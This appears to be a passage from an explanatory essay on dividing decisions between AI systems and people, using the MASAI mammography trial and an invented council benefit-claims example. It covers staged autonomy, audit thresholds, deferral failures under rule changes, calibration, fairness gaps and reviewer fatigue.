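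Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was clearly higher with AI support, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%. But sensitivity can rise without a matching fall in missed cancers. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should have about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Part of the difference may be chance. The rest are presumably cancers that would otherwise have appeared after the two years, or never. Finding them earlier could save lives if they are dangerous, but leads to needless treatment if they would never have caused harm.

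Some of the evidence on this is reassuring, since each group had only three cases of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that is especially likely to be harmless. But medium-grade cases rose from 20 to 29 with AI support, and Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that these could add to overdiagnosis. The researchers plan to study the next screening round, when the AI group should have fewer dangerous cancers if AI support mostly found them earlier.

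ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, divided the work differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. A high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This protects the radiologists' first opinions from the AI's influence but does not reduce the number of readings. Hernström and colleagues think MASAI may have found more additional cancers than earlier studies partly because its radiologists saw the AI's results while reading. If so, the AI's advice reduced errors in MASAI, unlike in the invented example with 48 errors.

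Results from routine screening also look favourable. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the cancer detection rate in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while the workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, the rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. But according to Allegretto, MASAI is the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results, so differences between the women or the radiologists may have affected these comparisons.

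### Staged autonomy

A council that doesn't know how accurate its system is can start by giving it very little authority. Under staged autonomy, the council gives the system more authority as its measured performance improves, and can withdraw that authority later. The council can also grant authority for one type of claim at a time. The table shows one possible sequence for salaried claims.

| Stage | What the system may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
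| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Silent test | Record decisions that officials do not see | Auditors find that it makes fewer harmful errors than officials on the same claims |
| 2. Advice | Recommend a decision to an official | Officials decide better with the advice than without it, and the system still beats them on the claims it would decide alone |
| 3. Limited authority | Approve claims and correct payments by up to £20 | Its error rate stays below the limit for six months, in every group of tenants |
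| 4. Wider authority | Reduce payments after giving the tenant time to reply | The council must renew this authority every year |

At the second stage, officials may agree with the AI because they have stopped reading the files, so a high rate of agreement is not enough. The council should therefore keep sending some claims to officials without the AI's recommendation, and auditors should determine the correct decision without knowing what the AI or the official decided.

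The sample also has to be large enough for each type of claim. With 10 errors in 1,000 claims, the system would meet a 2% limit. But if only 50 of those claims involve lodgers and the auditors find no errors among them, the true error rate for lodger claims could still be about 6%. The system could then move up a stage for other claims and stay at the advice stage for lodger claims. To rule out an error rate above 1%, the auditors would need to check about 300 lodger claims and find no errors.

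Reducing the system's authority should require less evidence than increasing it, because restoring authority late mostly wastes staff time, while withdrawing it late can lead to tenants losing their homes. Suppose auditors check 100 of the system's decisions every week and withdraw its authority if they find five or more errors. With a true error rate of 1%, they would do this needlessly only about once every five or six years. If the rate jumped to 5%, they would have a 56% chance of catching it in the first week. If the rate rose slowly to 2%, they would find five or more errors in only about one week in twenty, so the council should also look at the total over several months.

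Some events should lower the system's level of autonomy before anyone has counted its errors. These include a new rule on lodgers, a change in the payroll data, a software update, and a single serious failure, such as stopping support for a whole street. OpenAI lowered autonomy in this way when it paused its long-running agent.

The council can withdraw the system's authority only if someone can take over. If the system decides 600 claims a week and each would take an official six minutes, withdrawing its authority adds 60 hours of work in the first week. The officials also need to have stayed in practice, which is less likely after prolonged automation. Regularly giving them a random sample of ordinary claims would maintain their skills and give the auditors human decisions to compare with the system's.

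In breast screening, the AI might next clear the lowest-risk mammograms without a radiologist. MASAI doesn't provide enough evidence for that, because a radiologist read all of them. According to ecancer, the trial's first author also says that it does not support replacing health professionals with AI. A first step would be to count the cancers that radiologists found among women with the lowest scores and the interval cancers that appeared later in the same group.

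### How a division can fail

A deferral rule that works this year may fail when the mix of cases changes. Suppose 60 of the 600 easy claims in the invented example involve a new rule on lodgers. The AI applies the old rule with full confidence and gets 15 of them wrong. Its errors on the easy claims rise from 6 to about 20, and total errors rise from 38 to about 52. Officials would not notice, because the AI never defers these claims. Checking a random 5% of the AI's decisions would cover only about three of the 60 lodger claims and, on average, catch less than one of the errors. After a rule change, the council should send every affected claim to officials until it has tested the system again.

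The number of deferred cases can change as well. MASAI's software was supposed to give about a tenth of mammograms a score of 10, but only 7.2% received one. If the share had been 10%, about 1,500 more mammograms would have needed a second reader. The meaning of a score can also change when the supplier updates the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that a newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. Despite this improvement, a hospital that kept its old threshold could have a different workload and different cases for double reading.

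Both versions gave a score of 10 to only about 45% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read the rest. A lower score therefore doesn't rule out cancer, though a second reader would not necessarily have found these cancers, since some may not have been visible yet.

Scores can be overconfident for one type of case even if they are calibrated on average. Suppose the AI reports 99% confidence on all 600 easy claims and makes 6 errors, as its scores imply. If 4 of these errors fall on 50 claims from students, it is wrong on 8% of those and should pass them to officials who get only 4% wrong. The council would discover this only by checking the scores for student claims separately.

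If an AI system is overconfident about one group, the decisions it shares with people can be less equal than those either would make alone. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 8% of entitled self-employed tenants and 4% of entitled salaried ones, while officials wrongly refuse 1% of both. If the system is overconfident about self-employed tenants, it may decide their claims itself and pass the salaried tenants' claims to officials. If it does this with every claim, the wrongful refusal rate stays at 8% for self-employed tenants but falls from 4% to 1% for salaried ones, and the gap grows from four percentage points to seven.

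Mozannar and Sontag found a similar effect with tweets. Their AI wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as hateful or offensive more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the false-positive rates. The simulated expert had a gap of only 0.03. Yet when the AI deferred to this expert by comparing separate confidence estimates for itself and the expert, the gap in the combined decisions was 0.449, nearly double that of the AI alone. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not significantly reduce the gap. Madras and colleagues had better results by including fairness in the training, so that the AI deferred at different rates for different groups to counteract a biased decision-maker. A council has to test the fairness of the final decisions, since testing the system and the officials separately can miss the problem.

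Deferral can also overload the people who receive the cases. According to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), most methods assume that a person's accuracy stays the same however many cases they have decided. The paper proposes a method that models people as improving at first and then tiring, and that accounts for how each deferral affects later cases.

Deferring more claims to officials can make them less accurate on all their claims. Suppose officials have 400 hard claims and get 8% of them wrong. Another 100 arrive, on which the AI would make 12 errors. At their usual rate, the officials would make 8, so the AI defers these claims to them. But if the extra work raises their error rate to 10% on all 500 claims, they make 50 errors, compared with a total of 44 if the AI had decided the extra claims. The council could also hire another official or let the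 claims wait, though waiting harms tenants who cannot pay their rent in the meantime.

Finally, a deferral rule determines which tenants get an official's attention. A tenant may have a salary and a standard lease but have just separated from a partner whose income is still on file. The system would rate her claim as easy, so no official would read it. Tenants like her know things that aren't on file, so the council could let any tenant ask for an official before the decision, whatever the system's confidence. If 50 of the 600 asked, the reviews would take about five hours. Tenants who are used to dealing with offices would probably ask more often, so the council should offer the choice in plain language and by telephone, and check who uses it.

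Human review does not always benefit the person whose case is reviewed. Claims deferred to a person may take weeks longer, and in the Dutch childcare affair, the parents whom the risk model selected for review faced harsh demands from officials. People may also place little value on a review that happens only when the system is uncertain. In the loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, such a review did not make the process seem fairer. The applicant had no say in whether an employee looked at the case, and people might welcome a review more if they could request it themselves.
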